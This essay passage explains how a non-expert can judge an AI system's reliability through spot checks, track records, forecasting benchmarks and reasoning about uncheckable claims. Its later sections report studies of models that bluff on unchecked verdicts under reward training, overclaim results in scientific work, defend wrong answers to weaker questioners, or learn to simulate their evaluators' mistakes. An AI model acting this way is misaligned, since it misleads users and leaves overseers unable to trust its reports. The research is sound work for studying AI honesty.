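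A long review can also reject a true claim. If the organiser makes a mistake in 10% of rounds, and any mistake might look like a conflict, the guaranteed chance that a correct schedule survives 332 rounds is almost zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate both a minimum length that protects against false claims and a maximum length that still gives true claims a fair chance. Sometimes the minimum exceeds the maximum, and no review length meets both requirements.

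### Simulations without people

No human participants have tested this protocol. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model answered hard multiple-choice questions and another questioned it before accepting or rejecting the answer. The set-up comes from an earlier paper by Sedoc and colleagues, *Trust but Verify* (2026). The answering model is instructed to break its reasoning into small claims that can each be true or false independently of the others, and it may revise its answer under questioning. The table shows how often the questioner accepted an answer that the answering model had never revised. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, and the 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam are harder.

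| Answering model / questioning model | Test | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
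| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted right answers about four and a half times as often as wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair of models did no better than chance, and Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that Haiku lacked the knowledge or tools to check the harder claims and challenged only those it partly understood. In another test on GPQA Diamond, they told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, and Haiku accepted it in 12 of 198 runs. When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

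These results don't test the 5% guarantee, because the questioning models didn't draw claims at random from a fixed list, didn't keep an evidence value, and could accept an answer without asking anything. But they suggest that a weaker questioner can help with questions it partly understands but be useless on harder ones, which is a bad sign for novices who rely on conversation alone.

### Making one error show up everywhere

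For some problems, such as matrix multiplication, a checker can catch a single error without recomputing everything. To check whether C is the product of A and B, Freivalds' test multiplies C by a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies the same list by B and then by A, and compares the results. Suppose C contains a million numbers and only the one in row 5, column 9 is wrong. The two results differ in their fifth place exactly when the ninth number in the list is 1, which happens half the time. If other errors in the row cancel this one, changing the ninth number would make the results differ, so a wrong product still passes at most half the time. Recomputing 59 randomly chosen entries of C would catch a single wrong entry less than once in 10,000 attempts.

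As in a spot check, the source must not see the list until it has given C. Otherwise it could put all its errors in columns where the list has zeros, and C would pass every time.

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, a central result of complexity theory, extends spot-checking to proofs. It implies that anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. If the statement is false, every supposed proof of it in this form has so many flaws that the checker will probably find one.

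The rewriting relies on redundancy. For example, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 999 passes through 1,000 given values. The source can calculate that polynomial at a million points instead of listing the original values. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than 999 points, so changing even one original value changes at least 99.9% of the million. A full PCP also needs tests that the symbols come from such a polynomial and that the encoded steps obey the rules of logic. Lim and Yong's scheme has no encoding like this, which limits what it can catch. In their largest experiment, on a model with 70 billion parameters, they sampled 3 of 161 chunks, so they would have found a single faulty chunk less than 2% of the time.

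### Why most questions are not like this

Encoding the haematologist's 1,000 statements this way would not help her much. It would show whether the source had changed a statement since writing the list, but not whether the papers support the statement. A computer can check a step in a formal proof against fixed rules, but no rule connects statement 14 to statement 600, so an error in one would not show up in the other.

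Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that classical interactive proofs assume the task is a fully specified computation, but many tasks people give to AI systems depend on human judgment or facts from the web. The checker can consult these one question at a time but cannot write them down as rules. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with a single source works for all such tasks. If the answer depends on every one of a thousand judgments being right, the checker has to verify all thousand.

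The impossibility disappears if the final answer can tolerate some wrong judgments. If changing any 5% of the judgments would leave the answer the same, a source that reports a false answer must either misreport more than 5% of them or combine them wrongly. Checking 59 judgments at random will probably expose the misreporting, and an interactive proof can catch errors in combining them, since that step is an ordinary computation. Guan and colleagues built such a system and tested it with an image classifier standing in for the human judge. The checker typically consulted the classifier about 76 times per run, even when the full computation needed 67 million consultations.

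Chen and colleagues argue that tolerance is natural to want, because human judgments contain mistakes anyway, and that people can often create it by asking several judges and taking the majority answer. Tolerance would suit a contract reviewer who wants to know whether most clauses are standard. It would not help with a contract where one clause gives away the company, unless someone looks at that clause. Debate, in which a second AI system searches for the flaw, is one way to find it, but requires at least one of the two systems to argue for the truth.

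## Building and reading a track record

The haematologist's spot check worked on statements she could compare with published papers. She cannot check a forecast this way on the day the system makes it, but she can write it down and grade it once she learns the outcome. Enough graded forecasts make up a track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a novice can get.

### Goldman's argument

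Goldman asks how a novice who has no opinions she trusts about a field could tell whether an expert's past answers in it were right. He also asks why, if some of the answers are easy enough for her to judge, anyone needs an expert to give them. He answers that a statement can be esoteric when the expert makes it and exoteric later. Novices can't check a prediction of an eclipse in 2130 today, for example, but they could that year. If a novice learns that someone has repeatedly made such statements early and turned out to be right, she can infer that this person has some way of knowing that she lacks, presumably a stock of information and a method for using it. She can infer this without understanding the method or ceasing to be a novice.

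A correct answer is stronger evidence of expertise when the question has many possible answers. Suppose a doctor must choose among 10,000 medicines. If a good doctor picks the right one half the time and a guesser has one chance in 10,000, a correct pick is 5,000 times as probable from the good doctor. A correct pick should therefore multiply the odds that the doctor is good rather than guessing by 5,000, which is called the likelihood ratio. On a yes/no question, a source that is right 90% of the time is only 1.8 times as likely to be correct as a coin toss, so it would take 15 correct answers in a row to provide as much evidence.

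The figure of 5,000 is too high if the alternative to a good doctor is someone who always prescribes the most popular drug, because that person will be right far more often than once in 10,000. Goldman makes a similar allowance when he says the repaired machine or treated patient should recover faster than untreated ones.

### Keeping the record

Goldman admits that novices will only occasionally know an expert's track record. A checker can build one for an AI system. Whenever a patient starts a drug, the haematologist can ask the system how likely it is that the patient's platelet count will be back in the normal range three weeks later. She saves the answer, the date and the model version before the laboratory reports the count. She also defines recovery in advance, because a generous reader can make a vague forecast fit almost any result. The system must not have access to anyone else's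 answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments between AI bots and a team of professional human forecasters, and it hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

The record has to include every answer, and the scoring has to penalize skipped questions, or the source can answer only the easy ones. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score instead of their average. In its spring 2026 tournament, one bot had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st because it had forecast only 51 of the 297 questions. The haematologist could enter the baseline forecast whenever the system declines to give its own.

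The baseline is what a simple rule would have scored on the same questions. If 80% of patients with the disorder recover within three weeks on either drug, a source that always predicts recovery is right 80% of the time without knowing anything about any particular patient. A good baseline can be surprisingly hard to beat. ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests AI systems on future events, takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The forecasters it tests receive that price. In the forum post *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) counted 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for running so many tests. The median forecast of a group of elite human forecasters did not reliably beat the price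 either, so failing to beat it does not make a forecaster bad. But a program that copied the price would have outscored most of the tested forecasters, so a good score on these questions may owe little to the model.

### Accuracy and calibration

A source is calibrated if the things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The haematologist needs to know this because she will act differently on a forecast of 60% and one of 95%. The Brier score measures calibration and accuracy together. For each forecast, she subtracts the outcome (1 if the patient recovered, 0 if not) from the stated probability and squares the difference. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the patient recovers and 0.64 if the patient doesn't, and lower is better. She then takes the average. Suppose that eight of ten patients recover:

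| Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% for every patient | 0.16 |
| 99% for every patient | 0.196 |
| 50% for every patient | 0.25 |
| 90% for the eight who recover, 30% for the two who don't | 0.026 |

The source in the first row is perfectly calibrated, but it only repeats the recovery rate. The source in the second row predicts recovery for the same patients and is right just as often, but it scores worse than the baseline because it is overconfident. Only the last source can tell which patients are more likely to recover.

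A source can't expect to improve its score by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance of recovery is q and the source states p, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q. Readers should check whether higher or lower is better in a published score. Huang subtracts the Brier score from 1 in *Track Records* so that higher is better. ForecastBench now uses a Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always guessing coin-flip odds scores 50% on this index and perfect foresight scores 100%.

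### How long a record must be

Suppose the haematologist thinks the system is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 80% of the time. She wants odds of 20 to 1 before she settles on either. A correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and a wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. One mistake therefore cancels about six correct answers.

If the system is right 90% of the time, the natural logarithm of the odds rises on average by 0.9 × 0.118 − 0.1 × 0.693 ≈ 0.037 per question. Reaching ln 20, or about 3, therefore takes about 80 resolved questions on average. If 72 of 80 answers are right, the odds are about 19 to 1. She might need only 26 questions, if every answer is correct, or many more than 80.

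The number of questions needed to tell two sources apart depends heavily on how close they are in accuracy. About 8 questions are enough to distinguish a source that is right 90% of the time from one that tosses a coin. Distinguishing a 99% source from a 98% one takes about 960, although the second makes twice as many mistakes. A novice can therefore expose a charlatan quickly but will struggle to rank two excellent sources. These figures also assume that the questions are independent. Fifty forecasts that all depend on the result of one election are worth little more than one forecast. An AI system can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, so the haematologist will mostly be waiting for the outcomes that show whether the answers were right.

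Relying on short records can harm a whole community. Huang simulated scientists who estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their opinion, some more carefully than others. Most also give some weight to the opinions of the colleagues who have best predicted earlier tosses. Everyone sees everyone else's complete, correctly graded record. Yet these scientists ended up less accurate on average than scientists who ignored one another, and being consulted often was a much less reliable sign of accuracy. A few had good early records by luck, and their colleagues moved towards their opinions. Everyone's opinions were then so similar that later tosses hardly separated the good scientists from the bad. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until round 51 before consulting anyone, but only modestly when half of them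 chose their informants at random.

The 50-round waiting time suits this particular model, whose scientists are not novices because each has some evidence of their own. For complete novices, Huang points to Schurz (2012), who studies imitating whichever source has done best so far or a weighted mix of the best, and to Herrmann (2022), who proposes weighting experts' advice to politicians by past success. Such a novice can at most match the best expert available, who may not be very good. But novices in these models only listen, so the experts don't start copying one another as Huang's scientists do.

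### How a record can mislead

Newspapers and advertisements mostly report successes. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Someone who started with $35 and won 16 even-odds bets in a row, staking everything each time, would do slightly better. If 65,000 people tried this by tossing coins, at least one would probably succeed. The developer may well have skill, but to judge that, a reader would need to see all his bets and those of the people who tried something similar and lost. A company's published record can mislead in the same way if the company tested many versions of a model and reported only the best one. Metaculus guards against this by choosing its team of ten bots on one set of questions and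 comparing the team with the Pros on another.

Developers may also replace a model before its forecasts resolve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system appears on the benchmark's main leaderboard only 50 days after submission. For questions about next year, the wait is much longer. The old model's record doesn't automatically apply to its successor. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran bots with the same prompt and news service on different models, and the GPT-5.1 bot averaged 11.32 points while the newer GPT-5.2 bot averaged 8.62. The margins of error overlap, so GPT-5.2 may not have been worse, but nobody could have assumed it was better. Using only questions that resolve quickly shortens the wait, but the resulting record covers mainly short-range forecasts.

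Old questions with known answers are a risky test of the new model, because it may have read those answers in training. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, is about a set of coding problems that developers had long used to compare their models. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Forecasting tests have the same problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, gives reasons to distrust papers that claim AI has matched the best humans on questions that had already resolved, partly because many of them acknowledge that information leaked into their tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that questions about future events avoid this risk. The haematologist can also safely use questions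 from her own past cases, provided that nobody has published them.

### When the answer key is wrong

Platelet counts come from a laboratory, but other records depend on a grader who knows the right answers, and graders are often wrong on hard questions. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, after human review. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

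If a third of the answers in a key are wrong, a source that gets everything right scores only about 67%. A weaker source that makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key could outscore it. This matters most for a source that knows more than its graders, since some of the answers they mark wrong will be right.

OpenAI found something similar in SWE-bench Verified, where automatic tests decide whether a model's code is correct. It audited the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. If no correct solution could pass those tests, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so much of the apparent slowdown may have come from the tests. OpenAI has a commercial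 interest in which benchmarks people use, and The Decoder suggests that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better.

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can only raise the source's score, because it never finds wrong answers that were marked right. If a colleague grades the system's diagnoses, the haematologist should have someone re-examine the cases where the two disagree and a random sample of those where they agree.

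### AI forecasters against people

Forecasting has produced some of the best public track records for AI systems, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. The table gives the average score of the bot team against the Pros in each Metaculus tournament that compared them. A score below zero means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
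|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The 0.26-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), though this does not prove that the teams are equal. The Pros still look better individually, since four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a user who picks a bot at random should expect much worse performance than the top ten's.

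ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those, which it admits becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that hasn't been updated. Good Judgment has a commercial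 interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound, and the institute planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

AI systems have since competed directly with people. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, had cautioned in August that such tournaments are closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. Together, the results make it hard to argue that the best human forecasters are clearly ahead on ordinary questions about future events. However, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would follow if a party won an election.

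## Inferring reliability where nothing can be checked

A laboratory can settle a forecast about platelets within weeks. It may never settle the system's account of the patient's mutation, and it cannot settle the claim that the old drug would have caused a serious bleed within five years. If the patient believes these claims, she does so because the system has been right about other things. Her reasoning has three steps:

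1. The system is nearly always right about claims that someone can check.
2. The claims that nobody can check resemble those claims in whatever makes the system right or wrong.
3. So the system is probably right about the claims that nobody can check.

Spot checks and track records mostly support step 1. The argument also needs step 2, the similarity premise, and passing more checks does little to support it.

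### Why passing more checks stops helping

Suppose the haematologist is considering two hypotheses. On the uniform hypothesis, the system is 95% accurate on everything. On the split hypothesis, it is 95% accurate on claims she can check and 50% accurate on the rest. She gives the uniform hypothesis a probability of 80% and the split hypothesis 20%, so she expects the system's accuracy on claims she can't check to be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86%.

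She then checks 100 claims and finds that 95 are right. That result was equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds stay at 4 to 1. She still expects 86% accuracy on the claims she can't check, and would expect the same after 10,000 checks.

Checks do help her at the start, when the system might be poor at everything. Suppose she begins with a 50% probability that it is only 60% accurate on all claims, and gives the uniform hypothesis 40% and the split hypothesis 10%. She then expects 73% accuracy on uncheckable claims. Five passes in a row raise this to 84%, and ten raise it to almost 86%. By then she has nearly ruled out the poor system, and further passes can't distinguish the remaining two hypotheses.

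The ceiling depends on what she thought beforehand. If she had started with even odds between the uniform and split hypotheses, the ceiling would have been 72.5%. At 99 to 1, it would have been almost 95%. Two checkers who have seen the same clean record can therefore reasonably trust the system to different degrees, and a longer record won't settle their disagreement.

Her confidence falls further if a recommendation depends on several uncheckable claims all being right. With five such claims, the chance that all are right is 77% under the uniform hypothesis and 3% under the split one, if errors are otherwise independent. At her original odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the uniform hypothesis, the overall chance is 63%.

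### What can support the similarity premise

If a source uses the same method for answers we can check and answers we can't, its success with the first is a reason to expect success with the second. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) uses the discovery of Neptune as an example of something hidden that became visible. The planet is too faint to see with the naked eye, but astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. Newton's mechanics had worked for the visible planets, so people had good reason to trust it about an unseen one.

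The same reasoning later failed. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Explaining them required Einstein's theory of gravity, and the success with Neptune had given no sign that Newton's theory would be inaccurate so close to the sun.

The checker usually doesn't know how an AI system produced an answer. The system may reproduce the result of a famous trial from the many texts that report it, but piece together its account of a rare mutation from very little. Claims are often checkable because many documents state them, and developers probably trained the system on those documents. The system could therefore be less accurate on uncheckable claims even if nothing in its training encouraged bluffing. The haematologist can test for this by comparing the system's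 accuracy on facts that appear in a hundred papers and facts that appear in only one.

The two hypotheses predict different accuracy on answers that nobody could check when the system gave them but that somebody checked later. A few such answers are therefore much better evidence than 10,000 ordinary checks, which could not distinguish the hypotheses. Starting from odds of 4 to 1, one such right answer raises the accuracy she expects on uncheckable claims from 86% to 90%, and five raise it to nearly 95%. One wrong answer lowers it to 63%.

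These late results still leave out claims that never become checkable. A system could be right about everything that can eventually be checked and still do poorly on questions such as what would have happened to a patient on the old drug. Developers can eventually grade the checkable answers and use those grades in training, but they can never grade answers to questions like the one about the old drug.

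The haematologist can also look at how accuracy changes with difficulty. Suppose the system is right about 99% of claims that can be checked in a textbook, 97% of those that take a specialist an hour to check, and 94% of those that take a day. She might reasonably expect around 90% on slightly harder claims. If accuracy had dropped from 97% to 70% at the last step, she would have a reason not to extrapolate to harder claims at all. A smooth decline is weaker evidence about claims much harder than any she has checked.

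A claim that is hard to check may still be easy for the source to get right. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its operator a camera picture and laser scanner readings. The operator receives the same data as the drone's AI but can't interpret the laser readings, so the AI may judge an object's size and distance much better. The haematologist should therefore ask why she can't check a claim. The similarity premise is more plausible if she lacks only access or training than if nobody has any data on the question.

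### Interests and biases

A source with something to gain has a reason to be careful about claims that someone will check and careless or dishonest about the rest. Evidence of interests and biases, the fourth item on Goldman's list, therefore bears on the similarity premise. Goldman cites studies of cancer drugs in which 5% of those sponsored by companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits. Judging by the title of the original article, these studies were economic analyses. Such analyses depend on assumptions, for example about how long a drug's benefit lasts, and a reader does not check these by confirming that the sums are right.

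A rough calculation shows how much a reader might discount the companies' studies. Suppose companies and nonprofits studied equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were always right. Then 38 of every 100 company studies should have been unfavourable, but only 5 were. At least 33 of the other 95, or about 35%, should have been unfavourable too. After seeing a company study with no unfavourable conclusion, a reader should lower the chance that the drug deserves one only from 38% to about 35%. An unfavourable company study would be far more informative, because the company had no reason to want it.

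The assumption that the drugs are equally good may be false. Companies may choose to fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well, which would produce a gap without any distortion. Even so, a reader who can't tell selection from distortion has less reason to infer from the companies' accuracy on checkable matters that their conclusions are also accurate.

Goldman holds that if a novice has excellent evidence that one of two experts is biased, no evidence that the other is, and nothing else to go on, she is justified in trusting the second more. Bias can shape even a sincere opinion. For example, an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire has an economic interest in giving strong testimony. Goldman is more worried about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate to outsiders how strongly their evidence supports their findings.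 A novice will struggle to detect this, because the other experts she might ask have the same bias.

A source may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is checking it, in which case its record on checked claims is a poor guide to its reliability on unchecked ones.

### When training pays for claims nobody checks

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how a reward can produce a system like the one in the split hypothesis. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of answers that earn reward. In one task, the model sees a short program and must say whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail. A checker can confirm the failure by running the program, but no test can confirm an answer of "correct".

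The model receives a reward of b for answering "correct", which is not checked, and r for giving an input that makes the program fail. On a buggy program, it can bluff by answering "correct" and always receive b. If it looks for the bug instead, it finds a failing input with probability p, so its average reward is pr. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that models would remain honest when pr is greater than b. One of their models found failing inputs 73.5% of the time, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b.

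They tested the prediction in seven conditions, covering two code models, four versions of a logic puzzle, and school mathematics with "I don't know" as the answer that always earned a reward. They counted a model as collapsed if it gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the items where it could bluff. No run with pr above b ended in collapse, while runs well below that threshold did. Some runs just below it recovered because training also made the models better at producing answers that the checker accepted, until honesty earned more reward than bluffing.

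To test whether the checking mattered, Bottman and Oblomkov also replaced the checker with a lottery. It rewarded the honest verdict at random, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid, at the same average rate as the checker would at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, but only two runs with a real checker did.

The logic puzzle is a particularly clear example of how a checked record can mislead, because the model's checked work improved while it gave fewer honest verdicts. The model has to say whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. To show that it doesn't, the model must list everything that does follow, and the checker verifies the list. In three runs slightly below the threshold, the model initially gave the honest verdict on 94% of the statements that don't follow. Between steps 20 and 40 of training,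 the share of its lists that the checker accepted rose past 72%, from 66% before training. Over the same steps, its honest verdicts fell from between 37% and 51% to between 4% and 15%.

In the worst collapses, at most 3% of the honest verdicts were left. On the logic puzzle, such a model's verdict is almost always that the statement follows, whether or not it does, so the verdict is practically worthless. A valid list from the same model would still settle the question it answers, because the list is a certificate.

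Developers can't solve this simply by making the reward for the honest verdict as large as possible. When pr was three times b, both code models began reporting bugs that weren't there, and they recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. Starting with a high reward and then cutting it worked better. On the harder logic puzzle, models first trained with rewards only for valid certificates ended up 78% to 82% honest, against 20% to 47% for models trained at the lower reward from the start.

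The models were small by current standards, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and most of the measured thresholds rest on a single run at one end. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded the unchecked verdict, so their results don't show how often commercial training does the same. The results show that checked and unchecked answers can differ without any intention to deceive, and that a user would have to know the rewards to predict the difference.

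### Overclaiming in scientific work

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested larger systems. They gave nine leading models 178 opening requests that scientists had sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial research assistant. Three AI judges read the 1,602 resulting pieces of work, opened the files the models produced, and scored each piece from 0 to 10 on several dimensions. The most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges marked in 31.4% of their assessments. At least one judge saw it in 54.4% of the pieces, but all three saw it in only 12.9%.

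Two of the models overclaimed in under 10% of assessments, and two in more than 44%. The table lists the models' average scores in order of scientific accuracy. The honesty score covers invented results, overclaiming, and whether the model admitted failures and limitations.

| Model | Scientific accuracy | Honesty | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.12 | 9.10 | 8.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.64 | 8.78 | 8.51 |
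| Claude Opus 5 | 7.31 | 8.00 | 8.38 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.98 | 7.88 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.85 | 7.79 | 8.31 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5.49 | 5.41 | 7.76 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5.22 | 6.48 | 5.43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.69 | 5.96 | 6.54 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.62 | 6.29 | 3.85 |

The five most accurate models rank in the same order for honesty as for accuracy. Gemini 3.6 Flash is the main exception, sixth in accuracy but last in honesty. So models that do better work also tend to describe it more honestly, which gives the similarity premise some support. But the tendency is not reliable enough to predict how a particular model will behave.

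Every model scored higher for communication than for accuracy. The two sets of scores rank the models in the same order, except that Muse Spark and Gemma change places. This doesn't support Brueckner and colleagues' conclusion that judging the prose alone would rank the models in close to the wrong order. A reader judging by the prose would instead misjudge the size of the differences. Gemini scored only about half a point below Grok for communication but well over a point below it for accuracy.

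The judges may have given work they liked high marks on everything, which would make honesty and accuracy look more closely related than they are. They had no reference answers, and two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also contestants. K-Dense may benefit if unassisted models look weak, because it sells a research assistant with extra tools that the nine models didn't have in this test.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

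Bottman and Oblomkov found that a model that has stopped telling the truth may still represent it internally. Before the reward training on the logic puzzle, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish statements that follow from statements that don't. They then applied the same probe to ten models that had collapsed into saying that nearly everything followed. Given one random statement of each kind, the probe still ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

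If an AI system has the information, a user would like a way to get it out. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues define it as designing a training method that makes an AI system both capable and honest about what it believes, including on matters hidden from the people asking. In one of their examples, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers see the same measurements and can grade its answers about them. They can't grade an answer about sunshine, which nobody measures, although the system may have worked out how sunny it was from the other readings.

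An honest answer here means the one that the system's own picture of the world makes most probable, so it can be false. Friedl and colleagues imagine a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. He ignores their accurate report and disallows a good goal, but he is reporting what he believes. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the honest answer is the true one for a capable enough system with enough information. Developers might therefore hope to make systems honest by rewarding true answers.

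Another of their examples shows why this may fail. An engineer trains a system to judge whether code is correct, and every label the engineer gives is right. A system that reports whether the code is correct would do perfectly in this training, but so would one that predicts what the engineer would say about it. The two differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call the second system an evaluation simulator. For a novice, it is worse than a system that guesses on uncheckable claims, because it makes the same mistakes she would, so they look right to her.

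They prove two results about this:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable system that the training produces will be an evaluation simulator. An example would be a doctor who always marks an outdated dose as correct. Random slips need not have this effect.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, the training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This assumes that the training method is indifferent between all systems that are equally capable on the training cases.

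The argument for the second result is that pleasing the evaluator and telling the truth earn the same reward as long as the evaluator is always right, so the same behaviour is best for both goals. A method that doesn't favour one capable system over another therefore gives no assurance of selecting the one with the right goal. Once the questions go beyond what the evaluator can judge, the two goals call for different answers.

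The result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but an honest system remains possible. It does not give the probability that training will go wrong, just as the haematologist could not learn from her checks how probable the split hypothesis was to begin with. Much depends on the assumption of indifference, because real training methods favour some solutions over others, and it is unclear which of these two they favour. Reporting the facts is arguably simpler than also learning an engineer's blind spots, but a system trained on enormous amounts of human writing may already have learned a great deal about human mistakes.

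Friedl and colleagues also make the simplifying assumptions that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that a question means the same thing to both, and that each question asks for the value of one variable. Their result about learnable mistakes further assumes that an answer doesn't change the facts that determine its reward. Medical advice can change them, because the patient may follow it.

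One way to reduce the risk is to let the evaluator see more, as Galle's telescope did, though some answers will still be impossible to check. Another, which the theorem doesn't rule out, is to use evidence beyond the system's behaviour, such as its internal activity.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers have tried something similar with easy-to-hard generalisation, in which they train a model or a probe on easy questions whose answers they know and hope that what it learns will carry over to harder ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how well this works when the hard questions have awkward features. They trained a probe on simple questions about which number is larger and applied it to other tasks, using two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model. They also tested methods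 that use no known answers and rely partly on the consistency of a model's answers.

In one test, each method had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation to a solution changed accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and changing the tense changed it by less than two.

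Another test used public statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When Canavan and colleagues asked about accuracy, every method except some combinations of probes gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. A probe that has learned to tell true from false on easy statements may therefore pick up something quite different on harder ones.

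Easy-to-hard training did best at detecting malicious computer commands when nearly all the examples available for training were safe. On the larger model, the probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, while no other method exceeded 75%. Easy-to-hard training had an advantage because it trained on the number comparisons, so the shortage of malicious sequences didn't affect it. On the smaller model, the probe ranked such pairs correctly only 67% of the time.

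The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no agreed right answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. All the methods were about equally confident on both, even those that did well on the mathematics. Their confidence would therefore be of little use in deciding which uncheckable answers to trust.

Canavan and colleagues tried only prompting and probes, not retraining the whole model, and some of their datasets are artificial. They also didn't study models that deliberately interfere with such methods. Other methods or newer models may do better.

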